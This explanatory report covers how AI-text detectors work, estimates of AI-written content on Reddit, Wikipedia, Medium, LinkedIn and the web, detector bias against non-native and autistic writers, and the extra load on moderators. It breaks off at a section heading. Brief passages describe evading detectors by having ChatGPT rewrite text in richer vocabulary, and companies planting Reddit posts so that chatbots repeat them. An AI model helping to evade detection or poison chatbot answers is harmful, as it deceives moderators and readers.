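A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and usually choosing a likely one. After "My landlord refused to return my", it gives "deposit" a much higher probability than "ladder". A person whose landlord has borrowed a ladder will still write "ladder", so people's texts contain more low-probability words than a model's do.

The detector that Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fast-DetectGPT* measures this difference. It runs a text through a language model of its own, which needn't be the one that wrote the text, and calculates

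score = (L − M) / D

L is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words in the text. M and D are the mean and standard deviation that this sum would have if the model picked the word at each position at random, according to its own probabilities. A score of 0 means that the words are about as predictable as the model's random picks. Chatbots favour more likely words, which raises the score. In tests by Bao and colleagues, human-written texts scored around 0 and machine-written ones around 3.

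A detector scores each text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more AI-written text. Bao and colleagues report that their detector caught 80% of ChatGPT's text at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written text.

Short texts are harder to judge because each word provides only a little evidence. L − M grows in proportion to the number of words, but D grows only with its square root. If a chatbot's 400-word texts score 3 on average, its 100-word texts will average only 1.5. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, that people's texts average 0, and that the threshold wrongly flags 1% of people's texts.

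| Length in words | Average score of AI-written text | Share of AI-written text caught |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 42% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 6% |

### Comments from newer models

To test whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models imitate 300 real Reddit posts and reply to them. They then calculated how often Fast-DetectGPT scored an AI-written text higher than a person's. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

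The last two columns of the table show how much AI-written text the detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written text. The calculation uses the averages and standard deviations that Ibrahim and Zaki report, and assumes scores follow a bell curve.

| Model | Posts: chance of outscoring a person | Comments: chance of outscoring a person | Posts caught | Comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
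| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.79 | 55% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 30% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 28% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 19% | 1% |

At this threshold, the detector flags comments by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, no more often than comments by people. Part of the reason is length, since the researchers asked for comments of 120–300 words and posts of 250–450. They also gave the models the whole post when asking for a comment, but only a title when asking for a post.

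A second detector, Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, did better on comments, scoring 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, the newest of the four, was the hardest for both detectors to recognise.

These tests also left out the shortest texts. Ibrahim and Zaki's 200-character minimum excluded more than half of the comments in informational subreddits and almost three-quarters of those in hobby subreddits. Any estimate for Reddit comments is therefore weak evidence about the short replies that make up most of the site.

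### From flagged posts to AI-written posts

The share of posts that a detector flags isn't the share that AI wrote. It includes people's posts that the detector got wrong and leaves out AI-written posts that it missed. If researchers know how often each error happens, they can correct for both:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 4% of a forum's posts, and it wrongly flags 2% of human-written posts and catches 80% of AI-written ones. The true share of AI-written posts is (4 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 posts, AI wrote about 26, and the detector catches 20 or 21 of them. It also flags 19 or 20 of the 974 that people wrote, so nearly half of the flagged posts are false positives.

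The result depends heavily on the error rates when few posts are AI-written:

| Flagged | False positive rate | Detection rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 80% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 3% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 4% | 80% | 0% |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 11% |

Researchers usually measure the false positive rate on texts from before ChatGPT's release, since people wrote nearly all of them. The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has a collection of forum posts known to be AI-written. Researchers have to generate their own samples, which may be easier to catch than posts from users who edit a chatbot's answer or ask it to sound casual.

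### Reddit

For *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on text from 12 language models. It was about 98% accurate on test data. They ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments posted between January 2022 and July 2024, and the share flagged as AI-written rose from 1.3% to 2.45%.

On older Reddit comments the detector had a false positive rate of 1.70%. Correcting for this and for a detection rate of 98% gives an estimated 0.8% of comments written by AI in July 2024. The detector flagged only 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT's release, so 1.70% may be too high. Using 1.3% instead raises the estimate to 1.2%. If the detector caught only half of the AI-written comments, as later tests on newer models suggest it might, the two estimates rise to 1.6% and 2.4%. All four estimates are small, but the highest is three times the lowest.

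La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for differences between subreddits. They collected 38 million comments from 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and ran Fast-DetectGPT on them. To limit false positives, they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words), which removed three-quarters of the comments, and flagged only those that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written.

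The flagged share was low in most subreddits and months, with a few peaks:

| Subreddit | Highest monthly share of long comments flagged | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

Subreddits on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, had very few flagged comments. La Cava and colleagues call their estimates conservative because lowering the confidence filter from 99% to 95% doubled them. The extra comments could be AI-written ones that the stricter filter missed or human-written ones flagged by mistake. The researchers didn't correct for either error.

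The r/teenagers peak is the least reliable. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers read some of them and found repetitive text without punctuation. They suggest that earlier text-generating software wrote these comments. But repetition makes text predictable, which can trigger the detector, so teenagers typing the same phrase over and over could have caused the same result.

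Even at the peak, only about 2% of users posted any comments flagged as AI-written. Among those users, the flagged share of comments was usually between 10% and 40%. La Cava and colleagues conclude that a small group relies on AI for much of what it writes. That is plausible, but scattered detector errors would produce a similar pattern. If someone posts five long comments and the detector wrongly flags one, that person's flagged share is 20%. To count the heavy users, the researchers would need to look only at people with many long comments.

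### Medium, Quora and Wikipedia

Sun and colleagues found far more AI-written text on Medium and Quora than on Reddit. On Medium, the share of articles flagged as AI-written rose from about 2% before ChatGPT's release to 10% in December 2022, 30% in July 2023 and 37% in October 2024. On Quora, the flagged share of answers peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. The false positive rates were under 2% on both sites, so correcting for them changes these figures by less than two percentage points.

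The definition of "AI-written" matters more. Sun and colleagues trained their detector partly on human-written articles that a language model had polished, so it may also flag drafts that people wrote themselves and then asked a chatbot to improve. Such light correction doesn't make a text AI-written in the sense used here, so the true shares are probably lower than 37% and 20%. How much lower is unknown, because the detector doesn't separate polished drafts from fully generated articles.

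In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) tested 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 with two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars. They set both thresholds to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles (156), and Binoculars flagged 3.3% (96). They estimate that 4.36% contain significant AI-written text, which matches GPTZero's figure minus the 1% of false positives.

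The two detectors agreed on 45 of the new articles (1.5%). Among the older articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with none in common. This suggests that the detectors rarely produce the same false positives, so AI almost certainly wrote most of the 45.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of AI-written articles, including those both detectors missed. After subtracting 29 likely false positives from each, GPTZero caught 127 AI-written articles and Binoculars 67. If GPTZero found 45 of Binoculars' 67, it catches about two-thirds of AI-written articles, so the total is about 190, or 6.5%. The total is higher if the detectors tend to miss the same articles.

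Flagged articles had fewer references and fewer links to and from the rest of Wikipedia than new articles in general.

### Votes for AI-written posts

Readers on Reddit gave flagged comments about as many votes as other comments, and sometimes more. La Cava and colleagues compared the two in 102 combinations of subreddit and month that had at least 50 comments of each kind. They found no consistent difference in 76, and the flagged comments got more votes in 25 of the other 26. The exception was r/worldnews in June 2023.

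Ten of the 26 months with a clear difference came from r/relationship_advice. In those months, a randomly chosen flagged comment beat a human one about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. This average leaves out months without a clear difference, so it overstates the usual gap. Another seven of the 26 came from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, a period that began before ChatGPT's release.

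The researchers compared comments from the same subreddit and month, but didn't match them on topic, length or author. Flagged comments were 27–65% longer on average, depending on the type of subreddit. If people in r/relationship_advice prefer longer replies, length alone could explain the extra votes.

On Medium the result was the opposite. Sun and colleagues compared 16,600 articles, half of them flagged, and found that the flagged ones averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, while the others averaged 128 likes and 7.4 comments. Differences in the authors' popularity don't explain this:

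| Author's followers | Likes, flagged articles | Likes, other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 49 | 79 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 112 | 192 |
| More than 5,000 | 127 | 212 |

Readers may find AI-written articles dull without recognising them as AI-written. Alternatively, people who use AI may publish more articles and put less thought into each. Choosing between these explanations would require showing readers the same article under different conditions, which neither study did.

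### The web as a whole

The most careful estimate so far is for webpages rather than posts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a regularly updated open archive of public webpages. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9–24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

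The study used an open version of the Pangram detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written test documents. On real web pages from 2019 to 2021, the detector flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates. Assuming a 1% error rate on real pages would have meant counting many human-written pages as AI-written.

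To check that these older pages were human-written, the researchers ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

The estimated share of AI-written text varies widely across the web. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English, and 30% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. When sites were grouped by how many others link to them, the least-linked, such as those of small businesses, had the highest share (27.5%), and the most heavily linked, such as WordPress.org, had the lowest (11.6%). The estimate for pages with no English is the least certain, because the researchers had to use a single detection rate of 36% for all other languages, measured on text from 2023 models.

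Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same open Pangram model and reports a much lower share, about 10% of English-language pages. Pew didn't correct for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the model catches about 72% of fully AI-written English text, so correcting for the text it misses would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and different rules on whether to count pages that AI only edited.

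Both figures cover every page in the archive, including those written long before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center could date only 10–15% of the pages it sampled, and it flagged more than a third of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release. The difference between all pages and recent ones also matters for forums, where most of the text a reader finds through a search engine may be years old.

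These figures can't serve as an estimate of the share of forum posts that are AI-written. Common Crawl includes the websites of shops, companies and local councils, and it covers little that requires a login, such as posts on many social networks and in private groups.

### LinkedIn and X

The most widely reported figures for LinkedIn and X come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram offers a browser extension that checks posts as people read them, and The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports the extension's results for more than a million posts seen between April and June 2026. Short posts have 50–250 words, and long posts have more than 250. The table's last column adds the 2024 figures from Sun and colleagues.

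| Site | Short posts, 2026 | Long posts, 2026 | Sun and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 37% (October) |
| X | 9% | 29% | |
| Substack (newsletters) | 12% | 10% | |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | 2.45% (July) |
| Quora | | | about 20% (October) |

Pangram counts only posts that it classifies as fully AI-written, and claims to wrongly flag one human text in 10,000. Visokay and colleagues found the same rate when they tested a newer version, so false positives are unlikely to explain the high figures for LinkedIn. The sample is a bigger problem, because it includes only posts seen by people who had installed an AI detector. These people may read different posts from other users, or may have installed the detector because they kept seeing AI-written posts.

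Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector, reached a figure twice as high. Its *LinkedIn AI Content Study* classified 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as likely AI-written. The posts covered nine topics and had at least 100 words. The figures probably differ because the two companies sampled different kinds of posts and drew the line between AI-written and AI-assisted in different places. If Pangram's 41% were right for Originality.ai's posts, Originality.ai would have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human-written ones, and if 81% were right, Pangram would have missed half of the AI-written ones. Neither figure is a good estimate for LinkedIn as a whole.

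These samples exclude posts that a site blocks. Fortune (2026) quotes a LinkedIn executive as saying the company stops hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day.

### Estimates that don't judge individual texts

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI-written text without deciding who wrote each post. Liang's Stanford dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), does this using words that chatbots prefer. In reviews of papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as common as before, and "commendable" about 10 times.

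Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 30 of every 1,000 that chatbots write. If it now appears in 4 of every 1,000, chatbots wrote about (4 − 1)/(30 − 1), or 10%, of the sentences. This is the same correction formula, with a word in place of a detector. Liang's method combines many words, and its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points in tests on mixtures with a known AI share. In a similar test on sentences from scientific papers, Fast-DetectGPT gave almost the same estimate regardless of the true share.

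Researchers have used the method on consumer complaints, company press releases and LinkedIn job advertisements as well as academic writing. Its main weakness is that people may start using the words chatbots overuse in their own writing, which would make the estimate too high. It also needs a large body of older text of the same type, so it suits a big subreddit better than a new forum.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses a natural experiment with 13.8 million reviews of companies posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified if it can connect them to a real transaction, so fake reviews should mostly be unverified. The study therefore compares verified and unverified reviews in the days around ten dates when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices.

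In the week after these dates, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts caused little. The effect was strongest for companies with the most reviews and those with the fewest. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses use AI to attack their competitors.

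The data don't show who wrote the reviews, though. Better chatbots may also have made it easier for genuine customers to write complaints. One of the ten dates was 18 December 2024, when late Christmas parcels could have led annoyed customers to leave unverified reviews. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake before anyone can study them, and it may catch companies' fake praise for themselves more often than their fake attacks on rivals.

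This method detects only the change when a new model comes out. It misses everyone who was already using an older model, so it can't estimate what share of reviews is AI-written.

### People whose writing looks like AI

False positives matter more to individual writers than to estimates, which a formula can correct. If a moderator removed every post flagged by the detector in the earlier example, about half the removals would be mistakes on a forum where AI writes 2.6% of posts, compared with about 7% on a site where AI writes 24%. Automatic removal therefore makes the highest proportion of mistakes in communities with little AI-written text, and the same problem affects moderators who judge posts by eye.

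Detection errors affect some writers more than others. In early tests that Liang describes, seven widely used detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. People with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words, which detectors of this type treat as a sign of AI writing.

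Liang tested this explanation by changing the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with richer words, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. A non-native speaker could therefore use AI to avoid a false accusation, and people who wanted to hide AI use could do so just as easily. Asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in literary language cut the best detection rate from 100% to 13%.

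These tests used detectors from 2023, and some have improved since. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, says its errors are significantly more common for non-native speakers only in texts under 300 words, but most forum comments are shorter than that.

Autistic people have also reported that readers and detectors mistake their writing for a chatbot's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 subreddits for autistic people and the rest from 12 general subreddits with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism subreddits as AI-written, compared with 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and several features of style, the odds of a post being flagged were 25% higher in the autism subreddits.

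Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and posts in the autism subreddits were shorter on average. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on posts of more than 300 words, each cut to 300. The flagged shares were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the difference in odds rose to 50%, so length doesn't explain the gap.

OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, a much weaker model than those behind today's chatbots, so the result may not apply to current detectors. The groups are also approximate, because some people who post in autism subreddits aren't autistic and some who post in general ones are. This would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, and if its use differed between the groups, a few of the flags could be correct.

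## What AI-written posts do to moderators' work

A chatbot can write a post in seconds, while a moderator may need several minutes to decide whether it should stay. Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors report that AI-written text has added to their work, and Wikipedia editors now label far more pages as possibly AI-written than they did in 2025. But most of the evidence comes from people's accounts of the work or counts of the posts they removed, and it rarely includes how long the work took.

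### Seconds to write, minutes to check

Before chatbots, someone might have spent 20 minutes writing a 400-word answer that a moderator could read in two. The time it took to write limited how many bad answers one person could post. With a chatbot, the writer may spend half a minute, and a bad answer looks as polished as a good one.

Suppose five volunteers each spend an hour a day checking a forum's suspect posts, at three minutes per post. Together they can check 100 posts a day, and the queue normally receives 60. If AI-written posts double that to 120 and nobody new volunteers, 20 posts a day go unchecked.

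| Posts arriving each day | Minutes of checking needed (300 available) | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 | None |
| 90 | 270 | None |
| 120 | 360 | 600 posts |
| 150 | 450 | 1,500 posts |

A backlog appears only when more than 100 posts a day enter the queue, and from then on it grows daily. Moderators can therefore take on a lot of extra work before anyone else notices, and then quickly fall behind.

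AI-written posts may also take longer to check than other posts, because the moderator has to read to the end and look up the facts. One person could generate the 60 new posts in half an hour, but checking them at six minutes each would take 360 minutes, which is more than the volunteers have for the whole queue.

Volunteers could avoid a backlog by spending only two and a half minutes on each post, which would get them through all 120 in their five hours. They would probably make more mistakes, though, and a count of removals wouldn't show them.

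### What Reddit moderators reported in 2023

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, ranging from fewer than ten members to more than 32 million. The researchers looked for subreddits that restricted AI-generated posts or images, starting with the largest.

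Nine of the moderators thought AI-written posts were low quality. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where members expect well-sourced answers, worried about invented citations because they make a wrong answer look carefully researched. Ten worried about how the posts affect relations between members. People go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, and one of its moderators objected that a post written by ChatGPT doesn't contain the poster's own opinion, so there is no view to change. Suspicion alone also causes trouble, because members start accusing each other of using AI.

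Eight moderators worried that AI makes communities harder to run. Bots using ChatGPT had attacked r/AskHistorians, and its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff for help. A moderator of r/news described an influence campaign by accounts that had first built up reputation points with automated comments. Many subreddits use these points to decide who may post, so plausible comments that are easy to generate weaken one of the moderators' main defences.

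Three of the 15 moderators said that AI had increased their workload. One, from r/AskHistorians, said that AI-written content is "so fast for people to input" and much slower to assess. The study didn't measure workload, and its main questions didn't cover hours, so other moderators may have had more work without mentioning it.

Moderators described four kinds of signs that made them suspect a post was written by AI. The last column of the table adds a reason each could mislead them.

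| Sign | Moderators who mentioned it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Typical phrases, or a post that keeps repeating its point | 12 | Some people write like this, and newer models have different habits |
| The account's history, such as a sudden change of style | 6 | People write differently in a long post and a quick reply |
| A style that doesn't fit the subreddit | 4 | Newcomers haven't learned the local style yet |
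| False or incoherent claims | 4 | People make mistakes too |

Checking these signs takes time. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said they sometimes had to watch an account for a while before deciding, because they didn't want to ban someone who hadn't used AI. Six moderators also pasted posts into AI detectors, but they didn't fully trust the results. One from r/WritingPrompts, where members write short stories, had tried a tool that flagged every poem.

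A community can lose a good member by wrongly accusing them of using AI. An experienced editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) recalls being "infuriated" by a false accusation.

Lloyd and colleagues can't show how common these concerns are on Reddit, because they left out subreddits that welcome AI or have no rule about it. They also didn't test whether the moderators' suspicions were correct. Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, but they would rarely learn about the AI-written posts they had missed. A moderator of r/news assumed there were many, in a remark that gave the study its title. The interviews also describe an early period. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said AI had been a top concern in early 2023 but had become less of one by the summer.

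### Suspect pages on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every page, so it has better records of this work than Reddit. In 2023, some of its editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI-written articles. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the founders, explained in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that a few editors had noticed unnatural writing and produced similar text with ChatGPT. They then collected the phrases ChatGPT used most often so that others could spot them too.

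An editor who suspects that a page is AI-written can tag it, which puts a warning banner on the page and adds the page to a list. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors added 2,717 in the 14 months before December 2025, or about 190 a month, and 9,165 in the next ten months, or about 920 a month.

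The number of tags rose almost fivefold, but the amount of AI-written text may have risen much less. In December 2025 Wikipedia introduced a filter that logs edits that may be AI-written, making them easier to find. The March 2026 ban on most AI-written article text gave editors another reason to look. Each tag also records one editor's suspicion, and Morgenstern and colleagues didn't check whether it was right.

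Three of the 797 editors who added tags added 70% of them, or about 7,700. The other 794 averaged about four each. The work has started to spread, as the busiest editor's share of the tags fell from 53% in June 2026 to 25% in September, and the monthly number of editors adding tags rose from 128 to 163.

Editors also write shorter explanations for each tag. In January 2026 the typical explanation listed five features of the text, such as promotional language or odd formatting, but by August it listed two. From July, more than half of the explanations cited the AI noticeboard, a page where editors discuss suspected AI use, and most of those contained only a link to it. This probably saves time, because editors can discuss a person's edits once and then tag each affected page. It also makes it harder for someone who reads only the tag to see what is wrong with the page.

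Tagging an article is quicker than repairing it, and the tags don't show how much repair work anyone has done. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint from March 2026 that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". The complaint came from someone involved and included no count of the reports.

Wikipedia has fewer editors to share the work than it once had, and Reeves and colleagues found that the share of active editors who edit its rules and policy pages has also fallen, from a peak of about 9.7% to 3.5% in June 2025. The share who join discussions of those pages fell from 7% to 0.8%. The busiest 1% of editors now make a larger share of the edits to articles and to most of the discussion pages. If a few of them left, the others would struggle to replace them.

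Reeves and colleagues found no lasting effect of ChatGPT on the amount of coordination work, but their data end in July 2025, before the sharp rise in tags.

### Real sources that don't support the text

In August 2025 English Wikipedia began letting administrators immediately delete machine-written articles that nobody has checked, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. One sign that an article qualifies for faster deletion is a leftover reply from the chatbot to its user. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that because people could generate bogus content quickly, editors needed to be able to delete it "just as quickly". Both reports date from the policy's introduction, so they can't show how many articles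 administrators have deleted this way or how much time it has saved.

The policy helps only with careless articles. If someone removes the chatbot's reply, an editor has to check the article itself, which can take hours. The best evidence for this comes from Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to write for Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors.

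Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from the organisation's programmes since 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles. Only 7% had invented sources, the problem staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information in the article.

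An editor can often find an invented source with one search, but checking whether a real source supports a sentence means getting the source and reading it. At five minutes per sentence, an article with 20 cited sentences would take an hour and 40 minutes to check. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed the check.

Wiki Education reports that its staff spent far more time cleaning up the flagged articles than their writers had probably spent creating them. It doesn't give the hours, and the writers' time is its own guess. It also doesn't report a similar check of the unflagged articles, so some of the errors may be common among new editors who don't use AI.

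From the second half of 2025, the organisation checked its participants' edits almost as soon as they made them. Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, of which 314 concerned live articles. The rest were mostly for exercises and drafts, so staff could email the author before the text reached readers. Some alerts were false positives, especially for bibliographies and outlines, so the organisation stopped sending emails about those exercises.

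About 5% of participants had alerts for live articles that autumn, compared with the 25% that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend. The alerts may explain only part of the difference, because the forecast may have been too high and the organisation introduced new training at the same time. Still, emailing someone about a draft takes less work than checking a finished article sentence by sentence.

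### Making the person who wants the text check it

Editors can also save time by leaving the checking to whoever wants to restore the text. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a person's edits without reviewing each one if the community has established that the person has a history of using AI. The edits must match the timing and pattern of ones that are very likely AI-written. Anyone may restore the text, but must first check all of it against its sources.

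Suppose someone has made 60 suspect edits. Checking them at six minutes each would take six hours, but undoing them at one minute each would take one hour. But some of the edits may be accurate, and those will be lost unless someone checks them.

Wiki Education did something similar with its students. It allowed a flagged passage back if the course instructor could find each fact in the source cited for it. Many instructors tried and couldn't, even when the student had sworn they hadn't used AI.

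Moderators who can't judge every post sometimes restrict a whole topic instead. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI* (2026), the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, found that companies were planting posts about peptides and hormone treatments in the hope that chatbots would repeat them in their answers. In June 2026 the moderators banned separate posts on both subjects and moved the discussion into weekly threads, so they have fewer places to watch. The ban also prevents honest members from starting their own discussions on these subjects.

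### Spam on Reddit

Marketers have a strong reason to post on Reddit because chatbots often cite it. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that brands and spammers have flooded important subreddits with promotional posts, using increasingly sophisticated methods. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company tries to get brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that Reddit had taken down some of the company's posts. Her solution was to "keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals" so that some would always be there to cite. If new posts take little effort to produce, removing the old ones does little to discourage this. Ahmed also said that some customers had become moderators by creating subreddits for their own industries.

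In July 2026 Reddit announced that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first three months of the year. Reddit attributed the rise in spam caught to better detection and saw no meaningful rise in spam overall, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The Star reports that people saw 20% less spam than in the same months of 2025, but Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* says the comparison is with the previous three months.

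The 25,000 is not a count of AI-written posts. Reddit's *2022 Transparency Report* gives scams and karma farming (posting to collect reputation points) as examples of spam, and people did both by hand long before ChatGPT. A harmless comment copied from a chatbot also isn't necessarily spam, even if it breaks a subreddit's rule against AI.

The spam caught in early 2026 is also a small share of what people post on Reddit. A member of the company's safety team reported in *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates* that people created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. At that rate, the spam would be about one in 480 posts and comments. Reddit's own systems caught it, so volunteers mostly didn't have to.

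Moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025. That figure includes removals by Automod, a program that scans new posts and applies rules moderators have set, such as a list of forbidden words. In Reddit's *Transparency Report* for January to June 2023, Automod accounts for about 72% of moderators' removals.

The same report can be used to roughly estimate how much manual work changed after ChatGPT's release. Compared with the second half of 2022, Automod's removals fell by 5.6% and moderators' total removals, which include Automod's, fell by about 3%, so removals made by hand must have risen by roughly 4%. This change is small and covers months when few people used chatbots regularly. The estimate also leaves out posts that moderators read and kept, and the subreddit protest of June 2023 may have affected the counts.

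Automation does the most where the test is simple. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines about 11.8 million explanations that Reddit users received after a removal. Bots posted 86% of them, but the share depended heavily on the reason:

| Reason given | Explanations | Share posted by bots |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with the account | 5,870,000 | 95% |
| Formatting or structure | 2,050,000 | 88% |
| Quality of the content | 790,000 | 67% |
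| Breaking a rule or off topic | 1,220,000 | 64% |
| Spam or scams | 540,000 | 57% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 130,000 | 39% |

Programs can easily check a post's format but not whether a fluent post is spam, so moderators handled over 40% of the explanations about spam themselves. AI-written posts mainly add to the work of checking for spam.

Moderation logs could show whether moderators' work has grown, because they record each removal and approval. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses 4.3 million of these actions, taken by 783 human and 67 automated moderators in subreddits that publish their logs. It excludes every action after ChatGPT's release in order to study how moderators disagree without the influence of language models. A study that included those later actions could test whether each moderator now handles more posts, but it couldn't measure how long each decision takes.

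### AI tools for moderators

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses a language model to check whether a post breaks a subreddit's rules. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, contrasts it with Automod, where a moderator who wants to ban insults has to list the insulting words. With Rules Hub, the moderator writes the rule in ordinary language, and the model assesses whether a post goes against the rule's intent. Moderators choose whether the tool sends suspect posts to them for review or removes them automatically. They can also test a rule on old posts before using it, and read a log of the reasons for each action.

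Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities. It is available to new subreddits, and Reddit plans to offer it more widely later in 2026. Horne's article contains no figures on how often the tool is wrong or how much time it saved the moderators who tested it.

The effect of the tool's errors depends on whether moderators review flagged posts or let the tool remove them automatically. Suppose a subreddit receives 1,000 posts a day and 40 break its rules, close to the 4% that moderators and Reddit's staff removed across the site in 2022. If the tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 36 bad posts and 48 good ones. Reviewing all 84 at three minutes each takes moderators a little over four hours. Automatic removal saves that time but deletes 48 good posts a day, more than the 36 bad ones.

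Research on a different kind of tool suggests that some errors come from the moderators themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) studies classifiers, programs that predict which comments a subreddit's moderators would remove. The classifiers flagged even neutral mentions of "mod" in a test using 50 comments written by ChatGPT and Claude. Real comments containing the word also had high removal rates. Moderators may dislike any discussion of themselves, or people may mostly mention them to complain. Either way, a tool that learns from past removals can pick up habits that aren't in the written rules.

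Rules Hub starts from written rules, so it may avoid some of this. But moderators who test it on old posts will probably compare its decisions with their own, and may then adjust the rules until the tool reproduces their habits.

The tool may also be less useful against AI-written posts than against insults. A reader can usually recognise an insult from the comment and the discussion around it, but identifying a chatbot's comment depends on knowing where the text came from, which detectors are poor at determining for short comments. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup advises editors in its guide not to rely on detectors alone because of their high error rates. Wiki Education had much better results with Pangram, but it checked mostly long passages of prose, and its staff could contact the writers.

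Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. In the 2023 interviews, the moderators who described coordinated attacks with AI-written posts ran the largest subreddits, so the communities that would benefit most from such a tool may have to wait longest for it.

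## Rules about AI-written posts and how they are enforced
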